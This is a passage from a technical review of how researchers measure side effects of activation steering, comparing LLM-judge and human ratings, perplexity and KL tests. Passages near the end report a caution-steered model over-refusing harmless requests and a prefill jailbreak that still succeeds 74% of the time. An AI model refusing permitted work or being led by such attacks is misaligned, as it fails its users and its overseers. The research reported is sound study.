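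A random sample of texts to check can contain few badly damaged ones. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this by drawing 100 answers from each coherence grade assigned by their judge, GPT-4o mini, plus 100 from the unsteered model, for a total of 600. The model, LLaVA-Next, describes images, and the researchers steered it by editing its activations to change the objects in its descriptions. For example, steering it from lions towards backpacks made it describe two people with backpacks.

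Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw two answers to the same question and chose the more coherent one. Each pair got ten votes. Rajaram and colleagues plotted the preference rates against the judge's grades and reported a strong correlation but gave no coefficient. Choosing between two answers is easier than grading each one, and it doesn't require people to agree on what a grade of 3 means. But a strong correlation across the whole scale may come mostly from easy pairs, such as a normal answer next to gibberish.

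The paper also describes the human raters' task as choosing the more grammatically correct answer in the main text, but as choosing the more coherent one in the appendix. A fluent answer about the wrong subject could be more grammatical but less coherent than the alternative, so it is unclear whether this check covers topic drift.

Robertson and colleagues read several hundred scored answers and found that the judge's scores largely matched human preference, but they give no agreement figure. They tested the judge more thoroughly against two other models, GPT-4.1 mini and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by having all three score the same 88,000 answers from Gemma 3 27B. The extra judges were useful because the main judge and the steered model both belong to Google's Gemma family.

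For every pair of judges, the average coherence scores for each setting had a Pearson correlation of 0.97. But when each judge picked the best layer and strength for each trait, all three chose the same setting for only 9 of the 20 traits. Two of the three agreed on another 7, and all three differed on the remaining 4. The choice of judge can therefore affect which setting a researcher uses. However, the judges gave their preferred settings similar combined scores, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 across the traits.

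The only documented fault in these checks that people caught and a judge missed is the restated instruction in Macocco and colleagues' study. There is no documented fault that only a judge caught. Such a finding was unlikely because human opinion was the standard in every check, so any disagreement counted against the judge. Testing whether people miss faults would require texts with known faults, such as sentences that the researchers had deliberately broken.

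### How reliable are crowd ratings?

A disagreement between a judge and a single crowd worker may be the worker's error, so it helps to know how well raters agree with one another. Xu had 15 people from the research platform Prolific rate explanations on the same scale of 1 to 5 that the judge used. For each of 30 concepts, they rated one explanation from an unsteered model, one from a steered model, and one from a model asked for an analogy, without knowing which was which. They completed 1,318 of the 1,350 ratings.

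Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.637. Like kappa, this measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it works for any number of raters. Xu calls this agreement moderate. The raters scored only the quality of the analogy, which Xu's edit was meant to improve, so they might not agree as well on fluency or coherence.

Averaging several ratings makes them more reliable. If alpha is roughly the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as

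kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

For Xu's raters, this is 0.84 for an average of three people and 0.96 for all 15. A single rating from this group is therefore an unreliable basis for judging one text, but the average of 15 is quite stable.

Xu's judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.66 with the average human rating (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.76). Because the human averages are so stable, noise among the raters can explain little of the gap between 0.66 and a perfect correlation of 1. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the judge and the people used the rubric.

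People gave the unsteered explanations an average of 1.32 for analogy quality, while the judge's averages for the same three models on the full set of 300 concepts were between 2.66 and 2.79, about twice as high. For steered explanations, the people's average of 3.16 was within the judge's range of 3.03 to 3.53. The judge apparently scored explanations with little or no analogy too generously, which made the edit's effect look smaller. A correlation can't reveal this leniency because it ignores differences in average score. If a judge scored bad prose just as generously, it would understate the damage from steering, but Xu did not test this.

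### Cut-off answers and missing scores

Most studies limit the length of answers, so many texts stop mid-sentence, and a judge may mistake this for a fault. To prevent this, *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) includes a note in its fluency rubric that answers have a fixed token budget and that the judge should rate only the text that is there. Macocco and colleagues call each text a "sentence fragment" and tell the judge to disregard completeness.

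Cowley and colleagues' rubric still gives 0 to an answer that stops in the middle of a word, counting it as a real failure of generation. But tokens can be pieces of words, so the token limit itself can split a word. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, that 0 would make the overall score 0 as well. Trimming each answer back to its last complete word before scoring would solve the problem.

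An unfair penalty for cut-off answers may affect steered and unsteered text differently. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, strong steering towards compassion brought most of Llama's answers close to the token limit, so a judge that marks down unfinished sentences would penalise them far more often than the unsteered answers. Excessive length can itself be damage, but reporting it separately is clearer than letting it lower the fluency score.

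Sometimes the judge returns no score. When Macocco and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke toxic text, their judge often failed to rate instruction following, which they attribute to its safety guardrails. They left those results blank and analyzed instruction following using the experiments on harmless concepts.

Dropping the missing scores could bias the average, because the texts a judge refuses to rate are unlikely to be typical. Suppose a judge rates 80 of 100 texts and gives them an average of 1.8 out of 2. If the other 20 all deserved 0, the true average would be 1.44, and if they all deserved 2, it would be 1.84. Reporting the number of missing scores lets readers work out this range.

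Judges need to distinguish the steered model's refusals from answers that lack the trait. Robertson and colleagues' trait prompt therefore has the judge write "REFUSAL" when the model clearly declined to answer.

### Scores near the top of the scale

If nearly every text gets full marks, the score can't distinguish slightly damaged text from undamaged text. In Macocco and colleagues' study, 72% of texts got the maximum score for instruction following. In Robertson and colleagues' study, many settings had coherence scores between 90 and 100.

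This bunching explains why the correlations between the coherence scores of Robertson and colleagues' three judges were all 0.97 by Pearson's measure but only 0.52, 0.74 and 0.76 by Spearman's. An invented example with six settings shows how this can happen.

| Setting | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 92 | 98 |
| 4 | 94 | 96 |
| 5 | 96 | 94 |
| 6 | 98 | 92 |

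The judges' scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 0.43. The judges agree completely about the two settings that damage the text but rank the four good ones in opposite orders. Robertson and colleagues recommend the Pearson figure because ties near the top lower the Spearman figure. That is reasonable for testing whether judges can detect a collapse, but the Spearman figure is more relevant when choosing between two settings that both score above 90.

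One remedy is pairwise comparison, as in Rajaram and colleagues' human study. Two answers that would both score 95 can still differ, and a reader who sees them together has to choose between them. Another remedy is to compare edits at a lower level of coherence, where scores can rise or fall, as Heyman and Vandeputte do at 80.

### When the trait lowers the coherence score

Both types of rubric tell the judge to rate text quality separately from the concept or trait, but a judge may not manage this. Robertson and colleagues ran an experiment that helps test whether judges can, although they don't discuss it as a test. They prompted Gemma 3 27B to show each trait, without steering, and had the judge rate the answers for coherence.

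| Trait requested in the prompt | Average coherence |
|---|---|
| Professional | 91.7 |
| Google-centric | 91.0 |
| Humorous | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | 60.2 |
| Self-deprecating | 48.4 |
| Apathetic | 45.5 |

No activations were edited, so steering can't have caused the low scores. The judge may have marked answers down for being apathetic or constantly apologising, despite instructions to ignore traits. The answers may also have been worse, since apathetic answers do little to address the question. In either case, a coherence score of 45 after steering towards apathy wouldn't be evidence that the edit had damaged the model's language.

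Prompted answers can therefore serve as a baseline for each trait. If steered and prompted answers show a trait equally strongly, the difference between their coherence scores estimates steering's side effects better than the difference between steered and ordinary unsteered answers. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison at the coherence of prompted answers follows the same principle.

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered models towards toxicity, sycophancy and false claims to produce examples for training safety classifiers. Many reward models, which score how good an answer is, give harmful text a low score even when it is well written. The researchers therefore measured coherence with ArmoRM, a reward model that has a separate output for coherence, and used an LLM judge only to rate how strongly each answer showed the target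 behaviour.

### Sameness across samples

LLM judges and human raters who score one answer at a time will miss similarities between answers, such as those among the steered sentences about a 25-year-old student, unless a human rater remembers an earlier answer.

Deshpande and colleagues added two measures that apply to a whole set of answers. The first is the compression ratio, which is how much a file-compression program can shrink the combined text. Similar answers compress well because the program replaces repeated passages with short references. The second is the variety of 4-grams in the combined text. Both measures depend on length, so the researchers shortened the texts before comparing them.

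They steered two sizes of the OLMo-2 model towards four harmful behaviours, using four ways of making the vectors and ten strengths. For each combination, they generated answers to 100 prompts. Diversity consistently fell as the strength increased. Similarly, Macocco and colleagues compared the embeddings of different answers and found that the more successfully a method injected a concept, the more alike the answers were. Some similarity is unavoidable when every answer is about the same concept, such as carrots, but loops seem to have contributed too.

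Deshpande and colleagues then tested whether the sameness mattered when steered answers were used as training data. They replaced the harmful examples in a classifier's training data with steered answers and measured how well the classifier detected real harmful text. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced a better classifier than data from a prompted model did. In an example with OLMo-2-7B, the classifier performed best at a moderate steering strength. A harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and diversity predicted classifier performance more consistently across the four behaviours than success and coherence alone did. Diversity matters more for training data than for a single conversation, where a user sees only one answer and may never notice that other users got the same one.

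## Does the perplexity of the generated text track rated fluency?

Having an LLM judge rate hundreds of thousands of texts is expensive, so many researchers use output perplexity to test fluency instead. They compute the steered text's perplexity with a scoring model and treat a low value as a sign of fluency. Macocco and colleagues call this the de facto standard in steering studies. Word salad gets a poor score, as it should, but text that repeats in a loop scores better than good prose.

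### How a loop gets a good score

Suppose a steered model writes "The ferry leaves at noon." over and over, and a scoring model assigns these invented probabilities.

| Token | 1st copy | 2nd copy | 3rd copy | 4th copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ferry | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| leaves | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| at | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| noon | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
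| . | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **Perplexity of this copy** | 20.1 | 1.96 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| **Perplexity of the text so far** | 20.1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The first copy is ordinary prose and has a typical perplexity. Each later copy adds six tokens that the scoring model predicts easily, so the perplexity of the whole text falls. If every copy after the fourth has the same perplexity as the fourth, the text has a perplexity of 1.5 after ten copies and 1.3 after sixteen.

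Word salad has no such pattern. If every token in a text that begins "noon at ferry the leaves" has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000 regardless of the text's length.

A single grammatical error has much less effect. If one token in a 50-token passage with a perplexity of 10 is replaced by a wrong word with a probability of 0.0001, perplexity rises to about 11.5. A correctly used but rare surname could raise it just as much.

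A scoring model can predict a loop only if it receives the earlier copies. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had unsteered Pythia models continue Wikipedia passages, and collected runs of six tokens that each had a probability of at least 0.9. For genetics passages, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 made the text more repetitive and raised the number of these runs from 1,337 to 8,787. Part of that rise is automatic, because they computed the probabilities after applying the temperature, and a lower temperature makes likely tokens more probable. When they scored the runs without the preceding text, perplexity was almost the same at both temperatures, 8.5 at 0.7 and 8.7 at 0.2. The perplexity of short excerpts scored alone therefore neither favors loops nor detects them. Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that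 even the runs with the highest perplexity out of context were coherent.

### A correlation of zero

Macocco and colleagues compared output perplexity with fluency ratings. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3, for a total of eight models. They chose 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, and tried to make each model write about them by prompting, by fine-tuning and by three steering methods. Including the unmodified models, this gave six conditions per model, or 48 combinations.

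For each combination and concept, Macocco and colleagues generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens. They computed the perplexity of each text with OLMo2-13B and used OLMo2-32B to rate its fluency from 0 to 2, and these ratings agreed well with those of human raters. They then averaged each measure over all the texts for a combination and correlated the averages across the 48 combinations. Perplexity had a Spearman correlation of 0 with fluency, while the type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81.

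Five of their examples show why perplexity did so badly.

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The question is well formed, but its perplexity is nearly twelve times that of the loop. "Carrot" is an unlikely word after "the sound of the", and a short text provides little context for predicting any of its words. The loop and the plain sentences about vitamin A differ by less than one perplexity point, so no threshold could reliably separate texts like these two.

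Fine-tuning also produced fluent text with high perplexity. When Qwen3-8B was asked to describe a sound and include the concept of socks, it wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Macocco and colleagues attribute the high perplexity of such text to its originality and complex style.

Perplexity can be informative about fluency even when their correlation is zero. Fluency may rise with perplexity at one end of the scale and fall with it at the other, as in this invented example.

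| Text | Perplexity | Fluency | Distance from ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 2 | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| Plain prose | 8 | 1.9 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary prose | 12 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Ornate prose | 20 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Word salad | 400 | 0.3 | 3.51 |

The Spearman correlation between perplexity and fluency is 0 here, even though very low and very high perplexities both accompany broken text. The last column is the absolute value of ln(perplexity/12), which is the same for a fall and a rise by the same factor. Its correlation with fluency is −0.8, so in this example perplexity tracks fluency much better when departures from 12 in either direction count as a warning.

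The 48 averages also mix text from different sources. Steering hardly affected the instruction-tuned models, so at most 12 of the averages, from three methods on four base models, come from text that steering clearly changed. Differences between prompting, fine-tuning and steering, or between base and instruction-tuned models, could hide a relationship that holds within one model. The result is strong evidence against ranking different methods by output perplexity, but it doesn't show what happens when a researcher strengthens a single edit.

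Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. Their correlation gives little support to using it to compare models, because it compares averages over tens of thousands of texts.

### Why did counting words work better?

The type-token ratio tracked rated fluency well because the main fault in this experiment was repetition. When steering succeeded, the models tended to repeat the target concept. Fluent texts, especially those from fine-tuned models, had a varied vocabulary.

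Length may account for part of the correlation. The instruction-tuned models usually wrote shorter texts, which raises the type-token ratio whatever the quality of the text. They also had fluency scores close to the maximum, so the ratio could have predicted fluency partly by separating the two types of model. Macocco and colleagues checked that their measures changed little in relative terms with texts of 300 tokens, but this check doesn't remove the difference in length between models.

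They doubt that the ratio will be sensitive enough for future steering methods that harm fluency in subtler ways than repeating the target concept. The forest sentence from Eshraghi and colleagues' fear experiment already supports this doubt, because it is ungrammatical but gets a perfect type-token ratio.

### A collapsed setting at 1.15 times normal perplexity

*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) tested whether steering could serve as a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies machine-written text. Pletenev steered Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B towards formality, positive sentiment or complexity, and also in a random direction. At a steering strength of 0.6, the added vector was 60% as long as the activation it was added to. For each setting, the models wrote 600 completions of up to 150 tokens, and the unsteered model scored them.

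Pletenev reports perplexity as a ratio to that of unsteered text and treats a watermark as usable if this ratio is at most about 1.15. The results for formality were as follows.

| Strength | Ratio, Llama | Ratio, Qwen | Distance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 11.9 | too degenerate to score | – |

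On Llama, the ratio rises steadily with strength, as a measure of damage should. On Qwen, it first falls by more than a quarter. Pletenev attributes this to steering making the text more generic and so easier for the unsteered model to predict. He has no fluency ratings to test this, but loops alone probably don't explain the fall. If ordinary completions had a perplexity of 10 and looping ones 1.5, about 17% of the completions would have to loop to bring the ratio down to 0.72. This setting passed Pletenev's repetition check, so at most 5% of its completions had collapsed.

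At a strength of 0.6, about one Qwen completion in ten fell into a loop such as "singular and singularly singular", yet the ratio was only 1.15, which seemed acceptable. Without the loops, this setting would have been the study's main success, because a detector could still tell steered from unsteered texts after another program had paraphrased them. It scored 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a conventional watermark reached only 0.71 on the same model.

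The low perplexity of the loops may have masked damage in the other completions. Using the same invented perplexities of 10 for normal text and 1.5 for loops, suppose one completion in ten loops and the average, taken over log-perplexities, is 11.5. The other nine must then average 14.4, or 44% above normal.

Because perplexity could fall as well as rise, Pletenev measured the size of the change in either direction:

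d = | ln( steered perplexity / unsteered perplexity ) |

The last column of the table shows this distance. By this measure, a strength of 0.4 no longer seems to improve the text, but the measure still fails at 0.6, where the distance is smaller than at 0.2 or 0.4. The ratio passes close to 1 as it rises from well below 1 to far above it, and the distance is small there regardless of the text's quality. My invented table of five texts avoided this problem because each text had its own score. An average over hundreds of completions can be near normal because low scores for loops offset high scores for odd text.

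### Would a better scoring model help?

Pletenev scored the completions with the unedited version of the model he had steered, which might have been unusually familiar with the text. He therefore also scored them with Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from another family. With Llama, the collapsed Qwen setting had 1.13 times normal perplexity, almost the same as the original 1.15. This supports his conclusion that the low score comes from the text itself, since any competent language model can easily predict repeated words. The paper calls Llama a "judge", but it was used only to compute perplexity, not to rate the text.

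The theorem by Veličković and colleagues mentioned earlier suggests that even a better scoring model can't guarantee that a text with low perplexity is correct, because a transformer that predicts well can still be confidently wrong about some other sequence.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a single error, such as a false date or a missing "not". If a model gives 999 tokens a probability of 0.999 and the one erroneous token a probability of 0.01, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.006.

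The theorem is about wrong predictions, though, and a text can be hard to predict at one point and still read well. It also proves only that such sequences exist, not that steered models often write them. The measurements by Macocco and colleagues and by Pletenev are better evidence about steering, because edited models produced the texts that got misleadingly low scores.

Pletenev's solution was to count broken texts as well, excluding any setting where more than 5% of the completions were empty or had fewer than half of their 4-grams unique. On Qwen, this removed formality at 0.6 and complexity at 0.8. On Llama, it removed no further settings beyond those he had already excluded because their perplexity was more than ten times normal.

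The rule is deliberately simple and misses some failures. A setting can have up to 30 collapsed completions out of 600 without being excluded. A 150-word completion that is varied for 80 words and then loops to the end would also pass, because more than half of its 4-grams would still be unique.

### Where perplexity and ratings agree

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered models' answers about climate change towards values such as accuracy or social justice. Their vectors for different values overlapped, so pushing a model towards one value also pushed it towards others. They corrected for this by adjusting how much of each vector they added. Compared with uncorrected steering, the correction left judged fluency essentially unchanged and raised median perplexity by only 0.19.

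The two measures agree here, but this was an easy test. Both versions of the edit were moderate, at about 15% of the activation's length, so there may have been little damage to detect. The comparison between two kinds of steering also doesn't show how far either was from unsteered text, and a median would hardly move if a few answers collapsed. Even the small rise in perplexity need not be a loss of quality, since the correction was meant to change what the answers said. For example, when a user asked how to get a landlord to improve insulation, uncorrected steering towards accuracy produced economic arguments, while the corrected version gave specific advice such as measuring the insulation's R-value.

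Herbster and colleagues offer a more demanding comparison, because they increased the steering strength until some outputs broke down. To score an answer y to a question q from a model they had steered back from deception or coldness, they used the unsteered model with a system prompt s⁺ that asked for honesty or compassion:

H = −(1/T) · Σ ln P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, s⁺, q)

This is cross-entropy, the logarithm of output perplexity. For comparison, they scored the well-behaved model's own answers in the same way.

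They had used LLM-judge scores to choose the settings that had the strongest effect while keeping at least 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence. On Llama-3.3-70B, they tested three steering methods on each of two traits, and cross-entropy was lowest near the chosen strength in five of the six cases. The exception was uniform steering towards honesty, where cross-entropy rose at higher strengths.

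This agreement partly reflects the trait rather than fluency. An honest model should assign low probability to a deceptive answer, even if it is well written. Cross-entropy should therefore fall as steering makes the answer more honest, then rise again if stronger steering breaks the language. Because cross-entropy combines both effects, its minimum should lie near the judge's choice.

The results for Qwen3.6-27B separate the two effects better. With the two selective steering methods, cross-entropy stayed well above that of the well-behaved model's answers, yet at the chosen settings the judge gave the steered answers 92 to 95 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the well-behaved model. For honesty, the steered answers' cross-entropy was close to that of the deceptive, unsteered model, whose answers scored 94 for coherence. High cross-entropy in this test can therefore occur in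 coherent text that the well-behaved model would not have written.

The baseline also has an advantage because it consists of the scoring model's own answers, so even a good human-written answer would probably have a higher cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was more useful for uniform steering at high strengths, where it rose further and the judge's coherence scores also fell sharply.

### What can a score for the first 50 tokens miss?

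Herbster and colleagues computed cross-entropy on only the first 50 tokens of each answer, because their settings produced answers of very different lengths and later tokens are often easier to predict, since they have more context. The fixed window makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the later part of long answers, where damage has had the most time to develop.

Llama typically gave 1,000-token answers under strong uniform steering towards compassion, so a score computed on the first 50 tokens would cover 5% of such an answer. In the earlier loop example, 22% of the edited samples had looped after 50 tokens and 92% after 500, so a 50-token score would miss most of those loops. It would also miss every loop made of paragraphs longer than 50 tokens, because the second copy would start after the scored text ends.

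The window can't show repetition between turns of a conversation either, which Herbster and colleagues measured separately.

Scoring the whole answer would not necessarily reveal more. Once the model started looping, the predictable repeated tokens would lower the average perplexity and could make the answer look better than it did after 50 tokens. Topic drift could also go undetected. Perplexity may jump where the subject changes, but if the model then writes fluently about the new subject, the tokens that follow bring the average back down.

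### When is output perplexity informative?

A very large rise in perplexity is the most useful signal. When Pletenev steered Qwen in a random direction at a strength of 0.4, perplexity rose to 5,834 times its normal value, which differences in style can't plausibly explain. Pletenev describes the texts at the strongest settings as empty or repetitive, but exact repetition would have low perplexity, so some of this output must have been very unpredictable.

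Steering Llama towards positive sentiment at a strength of 0.6 raised perplexity to 5.1 times normal, but the setting passed the check for loops and empty text. It could have produced broken sentences, which that check doesn't detect, or unusually effusive ones. Perplexity is therefore useful alongside the count of repeated 4-grams, because a moderate rise like this shows which texts someone should read.

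A fall in perplexity should not count as an improvement in fluency. On Qwen, it accompanied output that Pletenev considered more generic, and in Macocco and colleagues' study the texts with the lowest perplexity included loops. If the ratio stays close to 1, the individual scores matter more than the average. If every completion has a perplexity between 8 and 15, collapse is unlikely, but a set with the same average could contain loops at 1.5 and word salad at 400.

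Small differences in perplexity are easiest to interpret when they are between settings of the same edit on the same model, with the same prompts, decoding rule and scored length. Even then, the steered trait can change perplexity by itself, as it did in Herbster and colleagues' honesty experiments. Using prompted answers as the baseline, as with coherence scores, would remove some of that effect.

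## When both kinds of test are run on the same edit, do they agree?

An edit can do well or badly on each kind of test, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Generated text is good | Generated text is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-text score is normal** | The edit is harmless, or too weak to matter | The fixed text doesn't bring out the fault |
| **Fixed-text score is poor** | The edit changed the model's predictions without harming its writing | The edit did broad damage |

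An edit belongs in this table only if researchers ran both tests on the same model with the same vector and strength. Turner and colleagues' results don't qualify because their wedding ratios and toxicity continuations came from different edits on different models. Studies that ran both tests give good evidence that a model can still write well after an edit greatly changes its predictions on fixed text. There is much weaker evidence that an edit can damage a model's writing while its scores on fixed text stay normal.

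### Large KL, good text

Entesari and colleagues tested their theory of sequence KL with MISVO, a method that searches for steering vectors suited to a single prompt. In the experiment where they measured KL, a small chat model, LFM2.5-1.2B, wrote 16 responses to a prompt in each of 16 rounds. A reward model scored the responses, and MISVO then adjusted the vectors to raise the score, with a penalty for changing the token probabilities. The researchers kept the response with the highest reward out of all 256.

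They compared MISVO with an older search method called AISP, with three variants of their own method, and with the best of 256 unsteered responses. The KL in the table is KL(Q‖P), summed over all positions of responses that the unsteered model wrote. Diversity is the measure from the grammar study, based on repeated 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. Coherence here means the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. Reward and KL cover 100 prompts, while diversity and coherence come from a run of 500.

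| Method | Reward | KL, nats | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256, unsteered | 8.89 | – | 0.688 | 0.671 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 | 0.719 | 0.654 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 | 0.726 | 0.663 |
| MISVO without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 | – | – |
| MISVO with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 | – | – |
| MISVO with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 | – | – |

Responses were at most 512 tokens long, so MISVO's KL averages at least 0.09 nats per token. That is more than 30 times the KL budgets in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, although they used the opposite direction of KL. An evaluator with a similar budget would have rejected this edit, yet its responses scored higher than the unsteered ones for reward and about the same for diversity and coherence. Across the five edits, the Spearman correlation between KL and reward is 0.3, so edits with a larger KL did not tend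 to have a lower reward. Five edits are too few to establish a relationship, and most came from a search for high reward.

AISP seems to be an even clearer example, with over six times MISVO's KL but similar diversity and coherence. But these two generation measures are weak. Word salad gets a high diversity score, and AISP had the highest diversity on all four models that Entesari and colleagues tested with these prompts. Coherence, measured as similarity to the prompt, can detect a change of subject but not bad grammar. A reward model should give gibberish a low score, but the same model guided the search, so the search may have found bad text that the model wrongly scores highly.

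Also, the KL is for the final vectors, whereas the reward is for the best response from any round of the search. If the diversity and coherence scores are for the best responses too, they may come from earlier, milder edits. In another result for the same model and kind of prompt, the average reward of AISP's responses fell in the later rounds. Entesari and colleagues consider this consistent with steering too hard but don't claim to have identified the cause. AISP's final edit may therefore have failed both tests, even though the search had already found a good response.

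The variant with a penalty on vector length changed the model by only 0.92 nats over a whole response. Its reward was 0.5 below that of the best unsteered responses, but each average has a standard error of about 0.3, so the gap may be due to chance. This edit is the clearest case of passing both tests, probably because it was too weak to do much.

The variant that penalised KL directly ended with a higher KL than MISVO, even though MISVO uses only an approximation. This may be because estimates of the full KL gradient vary a lot from sample to sample. Also, the penalty applied to sequence KL, which depends on text that the steered model writes, but the researchers measured KL on text from the unsteered model. The variant may therefore have done better on sequence KL than the table suggests.

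### Training a model to tolerate steering

If keeping KL low on fixed text preserves the quality of generated text, training a model to do so should improve its steered answers. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Steering Without Side Effects*. They steered the model towards caution with a vector computed by subtracting activations on compliant answers from activations on refusals of harmful requests, and found that strong steering made it a worse assistant.

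Their remedy, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model while steering is switched on. For each batch of ordinary questions and answers, the training program draws a steering vector v and a random strength, and adjusts the weights to lower

KL( fine-tuned model with v ‖ original model without v )

The researchers made the vectors by contrasting sentences about bad concepts, such as crime, with sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis. They left some batches unsteered so that the model would also stay the same without steering. They then applied the caution vector to the fine-tuned model.

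They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 scores the generated answers out of 10. A more negative strength means more caution.

| Strength | Original model | After KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At −0.5, steering lowered the original model's score by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20, so the training removed more than half of the drop. At −0.75, it removed only about a fifth. The main results don't include the trained model's KL, so it is unclear whether the KL was still high at −0.75 or the answers got worse despite a low KL.

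The training doesn't seem to have taught the model to cancel the steering altogether, although that would be the easiest way to keep the KL low. In one kind of attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. At −0.75, these attacks succeeded 74% of the time on both models, compared with about 90% without steering. Stickland and colleagues suggest that the vector still worked because the attack prompts were unlike the ordinary questions used for training.

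A low MT-Bench score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's language is damaged, either. Two system prompts that told the original model to be suspicious lowered its score to 3.54 and 4.44 without any steering. Stickland and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. The caution vector could lower the score in the same way, so some of the loss at −0.75 may come from well-written refusals.

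Their safety test had the opposite weakness, because the judge was instructed to treat nonsensical output as harmless. An edit that turned harmful answers into gibberish would have counted as an improvement in safety.

KL-then-steer also helped make the model less likely to agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. At a given steering strength, the trained model did better than the original on both kinds of test. It answered more multiple-choice questions correctly, where the answers are fixed, and scored higher on MT-Bench, which uses generated text.

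### Do exam scores fall with fluency?

Many researchers check for damage with multiple-choice questions instead of perplexity or KL. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two sizes of Gemma-2. Its test suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics, 11 of which measure side effects. The suite doesn't include perplexity or KL, but it applies both fixed-answer and generation tests to the same edits.

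| Scored from the probabilities of fixed answers | Scored from generated text |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam knowledge | Fluency, up to 128 tokens |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | Relevance to the instruction, up to 128 tokens |
| SuperGLUE, language understanding | MATH, easy mathematics problems, up to 1,024 tokens |
| BBQ, two measures of social bias | IFEval, exact instructions, up to 1,024 tokens |
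| | JailbreakBench, harmful requests met and harmless ones refused, up to 150 tokens |

The fixed-answer tests can miss damage that KL would reveal, because they compare only the listed answers with one another. Suppose the unsteered model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 and divides almost all the rest among B, C and D. An edit then raises "carrot" from 0.0001 to 0.90 and shrinks A, B, C and D in proportion. Accuracy doesn't change, because A is still the most probable of the four answers, but in free generation the model would write "carrot" nine times out of ten. KL(P‖Q) at that position would be 2.3 nats.

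Yang and colleagues plot exam accuracy and fluency against steering strength in separate graphs and don't report which falls first. Their results allow a rough comparison at one strength for the method that steered most effectively overall. That method is a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's edit, applied at every layer with a strength that varies from token to token. At the chosen strength, the 11 side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 11% of their range on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one. On a smaller set of concepts, fluency fell by only 3% of its range on the smaller model and 5% on the larger one, while relevance fell by 24% and 10%.

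If those losses also hold for the full set of concepts, the other nine metrics must have worsened by an average of about 10% on the smaller model and 13% on the larger one, so this edit affected fluency less than it affected the other metrics on average. We can't conclude that the fixed-answer scores fell first, because four of those nine metrics also use generated text. Average losses of 23% and 29% on those four would account for the overall averages even if the fixed-answer scores had stayed the same.

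The choice of strength also favours fluency. Yang and colleagues chose the strength with the highest harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency scores, so a setting that ruined fluency was unlikely to be chosen. They did not use exam accuracy to choose the strength.

Yang and colleagues also ranked the methods by their losses on each metric and compared the rankings. Most of the rankings were fairly similar on the larger model, but agreement was mixed on the smaller one. They suggest this is because the smaller model already fails many of the harder questions, which leaves less room for steering to lower its scores. On the larger model, one exception was the refusal of harmless requests, which had weak or negative correlations with most other metrics, so an edit that makes the model worse at exams can also make it less likely to refuse.

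Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of metrics affects how methods compare by drawing a million random sets of weights for the 11 side effects. Almost no steering method beat prompting on both steering effect and side effects when the weights were spread fairly evenly, but when a few metrics got most of the weight, at least one setting beat prompting on both in 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one. Using only one or two tests could therefore lead a researcher to a different conclusion than using all 11.

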